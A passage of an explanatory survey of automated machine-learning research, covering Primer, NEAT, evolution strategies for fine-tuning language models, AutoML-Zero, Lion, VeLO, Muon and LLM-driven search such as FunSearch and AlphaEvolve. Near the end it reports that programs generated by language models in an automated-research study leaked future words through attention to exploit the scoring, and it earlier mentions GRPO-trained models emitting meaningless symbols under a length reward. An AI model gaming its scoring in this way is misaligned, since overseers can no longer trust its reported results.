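The search found two changes that account for most of the gain. One squares the output of the ReLU activation function, so that *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*)². An input of 3 gives 9, and any negative input gives 0. The other change is in attention, which compares "queries" and "keys" to decide which "values" to pass on. Primer mixes each of these vectors with those of the two preceding tokens. For a single channel of the query at token *t*,

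$$q'_t = a_0\,q_t + a_1\,q_{t-1} + a_2\,q_{t-2},$$

where training sets the three coefficients separately for each channel.

Primer's well-known 4.2-fold saving is relative to T5, Google's 2019 Transformer. David So and colleagues also compared Primer with a T5 strengthened with SwiGLU and a simpler normalisation. All three models had about 540 million weights.

| Model | TPU-hours to reach perplexity 13.25 | TPU-hours to reach perplexity 12.69 |
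|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | 15,700 | not reached |
| Strengthened T5 | 4,600 | 16,500 |
| Primer | 3,800 | 8,300 |

At the first level of quality, the known improvements had already cut training compute by a factor of 3.4, and Primer cut it by a further factor of only 1.2. At the second level, Primer needed half as much compute as the model with those improvements. Such ratios grow with longer training at a fixed model size, so training the baseline for longer than is sensible can inflate them, as So and colleagues point out. They therefore copied T5's published training set-up exactly.

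Primer's gain carried over to larger models. With 1.9 billion weights, it matched an ordinary Transformer on 27 tasks using a third of the training computation, although that Transformer had no gate. In encoder-decoder models that fill in missing words, Primer was no better than the strengthened Transformer.

Squared ReLU has lasted best. NVIDIA, for example, used it in its Nemotron-4 language models in 2024. It takes one line of code, adds no weights and works in an otherwise ordinary Transformer. But it has not replaced SwiGLU, probably because the two do much the same thing. A gate that multiplies *Vx* by max(0, *Ux*) becomes a squared ReLU when the matrices *U* and *V* are equal. When Zhao and colleagues replaced SwiGLU with squared ReLU, average accuracy rose by 0.5 points at 1.2 billion weights, which was not significant after their correction, and by 0.9 points at 3 billion.

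Zhao and colleagues do not list Primer's convolutions in attention among the standard parts of current models. The convolutions require changes in three places in every attention layer and slow each training step. Most of Primer's other changes helped little. Sharing weights between queries and keys generally hurt, a much wider feed-forward layer helped mainly in small models, and multiplying some values by −1.12 had no effect.

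### Architectures in 2025 and 2026

People designed most of the architecture of the models whose layouts are public. Zhao and colleagues describe a standard design shared by Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. It is a Transformer with rotary position embeddings, which mark a token's position by rotating its vectors, and grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several attention heads share keys and values. It also has SwiGLU and the simpler normalisation used in the strengthened T5. People designed all of these components except the Swish function inside SwiGLU. They also designed mixture-of-experts layers, one of the few large changes that helped in the tests by Narang and colleagues.

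Search contributes more when a model has to fit a particular device or budget, as with LFM2 and NVIDIA's slimmed-down models.

The contribution of AI systems is harder to judge because the companies with the strongest models disclose little about their architectures. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the design came from people, from automated search or from the companies' own models.

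## Evolving neural networks

Evolution needs variation among candidates, selection of the better ones, and inheritance, so that offspring resemble their parents. It works without gradients because it only requires a score for each network, which can come from a video game or robot simulator that isn't differentiable.

Evolutionary algorithms can optimize a neural network's weights, its structure or both. Most early work evolved the weights of a network whose structure a person had fixed. AmoebaNet's search later evolved only the structure and trained the weights with gradient descent.

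### NEAT

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, which evolves a network's structure and weights together. A NEAT genome lists the network's nodes and connections. Each connection gene contains the two nodes it joins, its weight, an on/off switch and an innovation number. Mutation can change weights, add a connection, or insert a node into an existing connection. To insert a node, NEAT switches off the old connection and adds two new ones. The connection into the node gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first.

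Crossover, which makes a child from two parents, often damaged networks. Three hidden units can be listed in six orders without changing what the network computes. If one parent lists them as 1, 2, 3 and the other as 3, 2, 1, a child may inherit 3, 2, 3 and lose unit 1, a third of the solution. Parents with different structures are even harder to match.

NEAT matches the genes of two parent networks by descent. It gives each new connection the next innovation number from a global counter, and children inherit the numbers unchanged, so genes with the same number come from the same ancestor. A child takes each matching gene from either parent at random and all unmatched genes from the fitter parent.

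Suppose two parent networks each have inputs X, Y and Z and a hidden unit H, which an ancestor gained by splitting the connection from X to the output. The first parent, which is fitter, later gained a connection from Y to H, and the second gained one from Z to H.

| Innovation number | Connection | Fitter parent | Other parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X → output | 0.7 (off) | 0.7 (off) | 0.7 (off) |
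| 2 | Y → output | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | Z → output | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | X → H | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | H → output | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | Y → H | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |
| 7 | Z → H | – | 0.4 | – |

In NEAT, the child has the same connections as the fitter parent, with some weights from the other parent. It can combine new connections from both parents only if the parents are equally fit, because it then also inherits unmatched genes at random from either one.

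A new connection or node usually lowers a network's score until evolution has adjusted the weights. To protect such networks, NEAT groups similar genomes into species, using the distance

$$\delta=\frac{c_1E}{N}+\frac{c_2D}{N}+c_3\overline{W}.$$

*E* is the number of unmatched genes that are newer than all of the other genome's genes, and *D* is the number of other unmatched genes. *W̄* is the average weight difference between matching genes. *N* is the size of the larger genome, or 1 if both have fewer than 20 genes. With the usual coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.4, the distance between the parents in the table is 1 + 1 + 0.4 × 0.26 ≈ 2.1, which is below the threshold of 3 for separate species.

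Each species receives offspring in proportion to its average fitness, regardless of its size. If an established species of 100 networks has an average fitness of 50 and a new species of five has an average of 40, the established species receives about 58 of the next 105 offspring and the new one about 47.

NEAT starts with no hidden units at all, so the search begins with few weights and adds more only when larger networks survive.

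Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a simulated cart that must keep two poles of different lengths upright. In the harder version, the network does not receive the velocities and has to infer them from earlier positions.

| Method | Networks evaluated, velocities given | Networks evaluated, velocities hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming (weights only) | 307,200 | – |
| Conventional neuroevolution (weights only) | 80,000 | – |
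| SANE (weights only) | 12,600 | – |
| Cellular Encoding (weights and structure) | – | 840,000 |
| ESP (weights only) | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| NEAT (weights and structure) | 3,600 | 33,184 |

The difference between NEAT and ESP was not significant on the easier task, but NEAT was five times as fast on the harder one. This was mainly because ESP got stuck and had to restart about four times per solution. Without the restarts, their speeds were similar. Stanley and Miikkulainen left reinforcement learning out of the experiments, partly because neuroevolution had beaten it in earlier pole-balancing tests.

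Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT one at a time. Without the ability to grow networks, it solved the easier task in only 20% of runs. Without dividing the population into species, it failed in 25% of runs and needed seven times as many evaluations as full NEAT in the rest. Removing crossover had the smallest effect, raising the average number of evaluations from 3,600 to 5,557.

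NEAT stores every connection separately, which becomes impractical for large networks. HyperNEAT, from 2009, uses NEAT to evolve a small network that takes the positions of two units and outputs the weight between them. A small genome can thus describe millions of weights and produce regular patterns, such as strong connections between neighbours. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) compares this indirect encoding to convolution, which also reuses weights, but describes the encoding as far more flexible.

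### Evolution strategies

In his thesis, *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification*, Stanley (2004) warned that even if a good network exists, evolution may fail to find it among very many possible weight settings. NEAT's solutions to the easier pole task had at most four hidden units, while deep networks have millions of weights.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI took on networks of that kind in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s, keep the structure fixed and evolve only the weights. In the OpenAI version, each round starts from a single set of weights *θ*. The program makes *n* copies, adds random noise *σεᵢ* to each, and runs each copy through a whole game to get a score *Fᵢ*. It then moves *θ* along an estimate of the gradient:

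$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\bigr]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

The average score of the noisy copies changes smoothly with *θ* even if a single network's score jumps, for example when a tiny change in a weight makes the network press a different button.

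Suppose there is one weight, *θ* = 2, the score is −*θ*², and *σ* is 0.1. Two copies with noise of +1 and −1 have weights of 2.1 and 1.9, so they score −4.41 and −3.61. The estimate is (−4.41 + 3.61) / (2 × 0.1) = −4, which is the exact slope.

This method is easy to spread over many machines. Every machine has the random seeds that generate the noise, so each can reconstruct every other machine's copy of the network. The machines only need to exchange scores, each a single number, whereas in ordinary distributed training they exchange whole gradients, each about 16 megabytes for a network of four million weights. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

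Evolution strategies scored higher than A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and lower on the other 28. Training took an hour per game on 720 processor cores, compared with a day for A3C. The two methods used about the same total computation, but evolution strategies used a billion frames of play and A3C used 320 million.

In simulated locomotion tasks, evolution strategies needed about seven times as many simulated steps as TRPO, another reinforcement-learning method, to match its final performance with a hopping robot, and about eight times as many with a two-legged walker. With a swimmer, they needed only 0.3 times as many.

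Evolution strategies use only the total score of a game, while A3C and TRPO also use the timing of each reward. Ignoring the timing wastes information when actions have quick effects. This loss matters less in long games with delayed rewards, where the gradient estimates of simple reinforcement learning get noisier as the number of actions grows.

### A simple genetic algorithm

Such and colleagues at Uber regarded evolution strategies as a gradient method, so they asked whether evolution would work without estimating a gradient. Their genetic algorithm has a population of 1,000 networks. In each generation, it copies networks chosen at random from the best few and adds noise to the copies' weights. It also keeps the best network unchanged, and it doesn't use crossover.

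The algorithm evolved networks with more than four million weights for 13 Atari games. It had the highest score on three games. Evolution strategies and DQN, an older reinforcement-learning method, also had the highest score on three games each, and A3C on four. DQN used only a fifth as many frames as the algorithm, but took days to train instead of hours.

Such and colleagues also tested random search. Using about as many frames as the genetic algorithm, it beat DQN on three games, evolution strategies on three and A3C on six. Some of these games were evidently easier than they had seemed from the leading methods' scores. The genetic algorithm still beat random search on all 13 games, and the difference was significant on nine. On the humanoid task, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and performed slightly worse.

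### The number of weights

Evolution strategies have not replaced backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, because their estimate gets noisier as the number of weights grows. Suppose the score is nearly linear around the current weights, with gradient *g*. If the program tests *n* random directions, each with a pair of opposite perturbations, its estimate *ĝ* satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}=\frac{d+1}{n},$$

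where *d* is the number of weights. With a million weights and 1,000 pairs, the noise is about 32 times as long as the gradient. Making them equally long would take a million pairs. Backpropagation gets the exact gradient for a batch of examples at about the cost of three ordinary runs of the network. It requires a differentiable loss, which supervised training normally has. In reinforcement learning, the usual gradient estimates are noisy too, so evolution strategies lose less by comparison.

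However, a network with more weights is not necessarily harder to evolve. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model with duplicated inputs. It has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder, and evolution strategies perform the same once their noise and step size are halved. The difficulty depends on the number of directions in weight space that affect the score. On Atari, larger networks did slightly better than small ones.

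In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to train a small recurrent language model from scratch. The model's weights are 8-bit integers, which suit gradient methods poorly. With 1,048,576 noisy copies of the model per step, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained by plain gradient descent with the same number of text sequences per step. But evolution took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the two models had different architectures.

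### Fine-tuning language models

Since 2025, researchers have used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models already trained by gradient descent. The usual method for tasks with checkable answers is reinforcement learning, often GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies per step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36 percentage points, while GRPO raised it by 21. In a second test, which rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained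 with evolution strategies did not do this, even without the penalty.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the Countdown comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* and got a different result.

| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategies (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
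| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

GRPO did far better in the second experiment with both models, so much of the original advantage probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. Qiu and colleagues had tuned GRPO separately for each model, but only over a small grid. Abdi and colleagues report peak validation accuracy, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Across four tasks and two models, GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points.

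Evolution strategies have done better in other experiments. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of four tasks. After 300 steps, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

They also explain what happens to all the noise. In directions that do not affect the score, the weights take a random walk. With step size *α*, *d* weights, *T* steps and *N* copies, the expected squared distance is

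$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\approx\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}.$$

For their settings (*α* = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies), this gives a distance of 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3, so almost all the movement was random. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0.

Researchers disagree about whether this drift harms the model. Abdi and colleagues think it causes forgetting, because accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. When Hoy and colleagues trained on their four tasks in sequence, evolution strategies lowered the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, by 3.7 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.8. On an instruction-following test, however, evolution strategies raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

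Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that the cause is overfitting to small training sets. Both earlier experiments had used only 200 examples per task. Ba and colleagues found that most of the drift contributed little to what the model had learned, and that the model largely kept its other abilities when the settings were suitable.

When the methods used equal computation, GRPO improved the accuracy of single answers more, while evolution strategies more often produced at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. After training on school mathematics, GRPO fell below the original model on both of these measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies may therefore suit tasks where a program can check many attempts, while GRPO may suit tasks where the first answer counts.

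Cost was another obstacle, because every noisy copy has its own weights. EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar and colleagues developed, builds the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices:

$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,AB^{\top}.$$

With *r* = 1, the noise for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All copies share the main multiplication by the original weights, and each adds only a correction that takes little compute. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights and large populations. Each copy's noise is very restricted, but the sum over many copies can change the matrix in any direction.

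EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy on Countdown, and GRPO reached 23% with the same hardware and time. The model was RWKV, a recurrent network that needs little memory per answer, which let EGGROLL generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO could generate only 64. The two methods performed about equally well on Qwen models, which are Transformers.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026) halved the number of evaluations per noise direction in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*. Given the same running time, their version beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion weights and never did significantly worse. They did not settle how it compares with reinforcement learning.

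Evolution strategies now rival GRPO on small and medium-sized models, but the large lead that Qiu and colleagues reported has not held up. In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues still described standard methods for adapting language models as exclusively gradient-based.

Evolution has a clearer advantage when the objective is hard to optimize with gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to reward agreement between a model's answer and its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to networks whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, which have no useful gradient.

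## Searching for learning algorithms

Tuning and architecture search normally keep the learning algorithm fixed. A tuner may change the step size *η* in the update *w* ← *w* − *ηg*, but not the formula. Other researchers have searched for the formula, or for whole learning programs. This is harder because one wrong symbol in the formula can prevent a network from training at all, whereas a slightly wrong learning rate usually doesn't.

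### From learning rules to programs

In 1990 David Chalmers, now better known as a philosopher, used a genetic algorithm to evolve a learning rule for single-layer networks. Each rule computed the change in a weight from four numbers: the weight itself, the input *a*, the output *o* and the desired output *t*. The change was a weighted sum of these numbers and their six pairwise products, and evolution set the coefficients. Chalmers scored each rule by how well networks learned simple classification tasks with it. The best runs arrived at the delta rule, which dates from 1960, or something close to it:

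$$\Delta w=\eta\,a\,(t-o).$$

With an input of 1, a target of 1, an output of 0.3 and *η* = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.07. The rule gives a positive coefficient to the product *at*, an equal negative coefficient to *ao*, and zero to every other term. Because Chalmers had fixed the list of terms, his search was still close to tuning.

Genetic programming, which John Koza set out in a 1992 book, lets the form vary too. It represents each program as a tree. The tree for *x*² + 3 is a plus sign with two branches, *x* × *x* and 3. Crossover swaps a branch of one program with a branch of another, so programs can grow, shrink and change structure. A 1994 experiment used this method to evolve a learning rule for a four-neuron network, as Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) recount in *AutoML-Zero*.

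### AutoML-Zero

Real and colleagues searched for complete learning algorithms. Each candidate is a program with three functions, which share a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. Setup runs once and fills the memory with starting values. Predict reads an example and writes a prediction. Learn then reads the correct label and may change the memory. After training, the search scores the program by running only Predict on new examples.

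The functions use up to 65 mathematical operations, typically taught by the end of high school. The team left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Evolution starts from empty programs and uses the ageing rule from the AmoebaNet search. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, changes one of its arguments, or replaces a whole function with random instructions.

Such a search needs tests that take very little compute. Most tasks were to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images, after a random matrix reduced each image's 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The system also skipped any program whose predictions matched those of an earlier one. One processor core could search through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

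Only about one random program in ten million fit a linear relationship better than a hand-written method did, even though the team had allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the program's length. On harder tasks, the share fell as low as one in 10¹². Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its lead grew as good programs became rarer. In the DARTS space, by contrast, random search had done nearly as well as guided search.

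The best-known result is the rediscovery of backpropagation. The labels came from "teacher" networks with two layers and random weights. When the search used a single teacher, evolution simply copied that teacher's weights into the program. With up to 100 teachers it had to find a way to learn the weights, and one run produced this program, where *M* and *v* are the two layers' weights:

$$h=\max(0,Mx),\qquad \hat y=v\cdot h,\qquad \delta=\eta\,(y-\hat y),$$

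$$M\leftarrow M+\delta\,(v\odot s)\,x^{\top},\qquad v\leftarrow v+\delta\,s.$$

Here each entry of *s* is 1 if the corresponding hidden unit is active and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The update of *M* matches backpropagation exactly, but the update of *v* is an approximation, since the exact one has *h* in place of *s*. The team again helped the search considerably by fixing the program's length and allowing only operations that a two-layer network uses.

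A larger experiment dropped those restrictions and ran 10,000 processes. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The best program added noise to its input, scaled each gradient to the same length and summed its weights over the course of training. These steps all resemble known techniques. On full-size pictures, the program was 84.06% accurate, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network. The comparison was fair because the team spent as much computation tuning the network as finding and tuning the program.

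AutoML-Zero was also far from practical use. Convolutional networks of the time correctly classified more than 97% of CIFAR-10 images across all ten classes. AutoML-Zero's programs handled one example at a time and could not express convolution. People also had to identify by hand which constants in an evolved program acted as hyperparameters before they could tune it for a new task.

A smaller experiment gives the clearest evidence that evolution adapted programs to their tasks. Programs evolved a falling learning rate in all 30 runs when training was short, but in three of 30 when training made ten times as many passes through the data.

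### Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) narrowed the search to the optimiser, the part of a training program that turns gradients into weight changes. None of the two million random programs they tried was as good as AdamW, the standard hand-designed optimiser, and they started evolution from copies of AdamW.

Each test took up to 20 minutes on one TPU, and the whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days. Many programs kept improving on these small tests while getting worse on larger ones, so the team kept only those that also won on tasks ten and then a hundred times as large. The researchers then simplified the chosen program, removing, for example, an arcsine that made no difference to the results. They called what was left Lion:

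$$c=\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\bigl(\text{sign}(c)+\lambda w\bigr),\qquad m\leftarrow\beta_2 m+(1-\beta_2)\,g.$$

The momentum *m* is a running average of past gradients, *λ* is the weight decay, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ are normally 0.9 and 0.99. AdamW, without its correction for the first few steps, is

$$m\leftarrow 0.9\,m+0.1\,g,\qquad v\leftarrow 0.999\,v+0.001\,g^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\bigl(m/\sqrt v+\lambda w\bigr).$$

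Suppose that *m* is 0.5, *v* is 1, the new gradient is −2 and there is no weight decay. Both methods combine momentum and gradient to get 0.25. AdamW divides this by about 1 and lowers the weight by 0.25*η*. Lion uses only the sign and lowers the weight by *η*. Lion therefore moves every weight by the same amount at each step, and it needs a smaller learning rate than AdamW. Lion also stores one extra number per weight, while AdamW stores two.

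The evolved programs scored better than AdamW even when Chen and colleagues tuned AdamW's constants with four times the computation of a search run. Gains on real tasks were uneven. A Vision Transformer improved from 75.5% to 77.4% on ImageNet, but only from 80.1% to 80.8% when training included strong image distortions, and ResNet-50 gained 0.1 points. On the largest collection of text, Lion reached the same perplexity as Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, though the models trained with Lion did slightly better on tasks. Google has used Lion in its model for predicting clicks on search adverts.

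Updates based on the sign of the gradient go back to 1993, so the newer part of Lion is its use of two different averages. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that produced sign-based updates. That search scored candidates on runs of only 500 steps, so its result is weak evidence about long training.

### Neural networks as optimisers

An optimiser can also be a neural network that takes in gradients and outputs weight changes. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues trained recurrent networks to do this. The trained networks beat general-purpose hand-designed optimisers on their training tasks and on similar tasks.

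The largest attempt was Google's *VeLO* (2022), an optimiser by Metz, Harrison and colleagues in which a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units, computes the change to each weight. A larger recurrent network sets the tiny network's weights separately for each weight matrix in the model being trained. The larger network receives the loss and the fraction of training completed, so it can develop its own learning-rate schedule. The team trained VeLO with evolution strategies for about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly 40 times the processor time of the search for Lion.

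Without tuning, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on each of 83 small tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. NAdamW, a variant of Adam, was a better test because it used the best of 1,000 settings for each task. A single run of VeLO beat it on more than 85% of the tasks. But these tasks resembled the ones VeLO was trained on, and it fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it did worse than Adafactor without tuning.

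Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO independently in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* They used four larger tasks and left the rival optimisers at their default settings. An optimiser would score 1 if it reached the target fastest on every task.

| Optimiser | Training targets | Validation targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |

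Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO does not provide faster training. In their results, this holds for training loss, but VeLO was the fastest of the three at reaching validation targets. They suggest that it overfitted less because it fitted the training data less closely. VeLO also still requires the user to set a hyperparameter, the number of training steps, in advance. When Rezk and colleagues set it to 75% of the full number, VeLO reached one training target that it had missed before and missed another that it had reached.

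### AlgoPerf and Muon

The four tasks came from AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long an optimiser takes to train various models to a set quality on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first competition. Distributed Shampoo, which was designed by hand, won the track that let entrants tune their settings, training about 28% faster than a tuned NAdamW. In the track without tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. It was also designed by hand, and averages the weights over time instead of lowering the learning rate.

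*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 newer entries, each using one setting for all nine tasks. None of the entries was a neural network like VeLO.

| Entry | Rank | Score | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 1 | 0.57 | 6 of 9 |
| AdEMAMix, with settings that make it act like AdamW | 2 | 0.52 | 6 of 9 |
| Muon | 6 | 0.42 | 4 of 9 |
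| Lion | 11 | 0.28 | 4 of 9 |

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues designed by hand in 2024, treats the momentum of a layer as a matrix *M* and replaces it with

$$O=M\,(M^{\top}M)^{-1/2}.$$

The formula makes all the singular values of *M* equal, so no direction dominates the step. For example, if *M* is diagonal with entries 3 and 0.1, both entries become 1. If *M* is a single number, the formula gives its sign, as in Lion.

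The ranking depends on how well one setting suits nine different tasks. When Kasimbeg and colleagues tuned four optimisers separately for each task, Muon scored highest, with 1.97 against 1.51 for NAdamW. They did not include Lion in that test, so its low rank may partly reflect a poor choice of settings. Still, Lion, the best-known optimiser from an automated search, ranked below several well-tuned optimisers designed by hand.

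### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind has a stronger result in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues replaced the hand-written update rule with a neural network. The network takes an agent's recent predictions, actions and rewards as input, and outputs targets for what the agent should predict and do next. The team kept some standard parts, such as a prediction of each action's value, but did not specify what other predictions should mean. They trained the rule by gradient descent, using the later rewards of many agents that were learning with it.

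A learning rule trained on 57 Atari games outperformed every earlier published method on those games, including DeepMind's own MuZero. The comparison favours the rule because it was trained on the same games. It also beat MuZero and other published methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in its training, which is a more convincing result.

### Language models as the source of mutations

Most random mutations to a program are useless. A language model can read the program and propose a change that usually runs and may draw on published research. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) prompted a model to improve on some of the best versions so far of a short function, then ran each reply to score it. It found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line, beating the previous record of 496. People had written the rest of the program, so the search covered only its central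 function.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, can edit whole files. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Shmuel Winograd's 1968 method also needs only 48 for ordinary numbers, but unlike AlphaEvolve's, it cannot be applied repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This did not change the learning algorithm, because the routine does the same arithmetic in less time.

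ASI-Arch (2025), from Yixiu Liu and colleagues, used language-model agents to design network architectures. It ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU-hours and reported 106 designs as state of the art. It compared these with small models that use linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that needs less compute, so the result does not show an advance on the Transformers in general use. The team also presented the steady growth in the number of successful designs as a scaling law for discovery, but the count of designs that beat a fixed baseline can keep growing even if the best design never improves.

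In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) let language models propose any change to two training programs. A model wrote the code for each idea, and the system ran it and returned the score. In later rounds, the model either combined ideas that had beaten the baseline or looked for new ones.

| Task | Starting program | Best program found | Best human result |
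|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics after fine-tuning a small model | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train a small language model to a set loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in the first row is the best by students on a Stanford course. The search also chose its winner from about 500 ideas by the same validation score that the table reports, so its 0.6-point lead means little. The winning idea was to simplify the learning rule and then tune its hyperparameters carefully. The human result in the second row came from experts who had competed publicly to speed up the same task, and their program was nine times as fast as the search's.

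With GPT-5, searching with feedback clearly beat independently sampling the same number of ideas. But results from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better programs over more rounds.

Si and colleagues also used the scores to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning. Its ideas improved on average, but its best ideas did not. For the language-model task, 51 of the first 128 ideas proposed one of two simple changes, either using a different normalisation layer or averaging the weights over time. By the end of training, 119 of 128 did. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were more likely to fail when run, which probably trained the model to favour simple changes.

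Language models propose better-informed changes than earlier search methods did, and they can change almost any part of the code. People still choose the task, write the starting program and decide how to score the results. They also have to prevent programs from exploiting flaws in the scoring. During development, several generated programs changed the attention mechanism so that it leaked future words to the model, and Si and colleagues rewrote the final test to prevent this.

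Language models that are free to change a learning algorithm often leave it alone. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), Chi, Li and colleagues gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects, then ran the new code from scratch. On a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1, the agents averaged 0.166, and 124 of 290 attempts scored below 0.1. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 kept the learning procedure and adjusted such things as hyperparameters and training length. Agents had made similar changes in autoresearch, an earlier setup with a single file to edit.

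The 122 submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, while the others averaged 0.126. The type of change may not explain the entire difference, because agents set to reason for longer attempted such changes more often and may also have written better code.

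## Learning to learn, from the 1980s to few-shot classification

Learned optimisers are one form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which many tasks share a rule for updating weights. In other forms, they share starting weights, a way of comparing pictures, or knowledge of which algorithm suits which problem.

### Definition

A meta-learning problem consists of a distribution of tasks, an inner learner and an outer objective. Each task *T* drawn from the distribution *p*(*T*) has its own training examples and test examples. The inner learner *A* turns one task's training examples into a predictor, with the help of some settings *φ* that all tasks share. The outer objective is the predictors' average loss on the test examples. This is the nested formula for many tasks again, except that *A* can be any learner, not only one that minimises a training loss:

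$$\min_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\Bigl[L\bigl(A(D_T^{\text{train}};\varphi),\,D_T^{\text{test}}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Researchers choose *φ* using one set of tasks and evaluate it on held-out tasks. Each task therefore serves as a single example does in ordinary learning, and a meta-learner can overfit to its training tasks just as a network can overfit to its training photographs.

Multi-task learning trains one network on several fixed tasks by minimising the sum of their losses. It has no inner learner, and its goal is good performance on those same tasks. Transfer learning, which includes ordinary pretraining, lacks the outer objective.

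Finn and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with meta-learning in an experiment where each task was to predict a sine wave from a few of its points. The waves varied in height (0.1 to 5) and phase, so a network trained on all of them at once gets contradictory answers for the same input. The best it can do is learn their average, a single wave with a height of about 1.6. When fine-tuned on five points from a new wave, such a network overfitted badly. A network with meta-learned starting weights adapted well, and it could fill in half of a wave from points that all lay in the other half.

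### Early work

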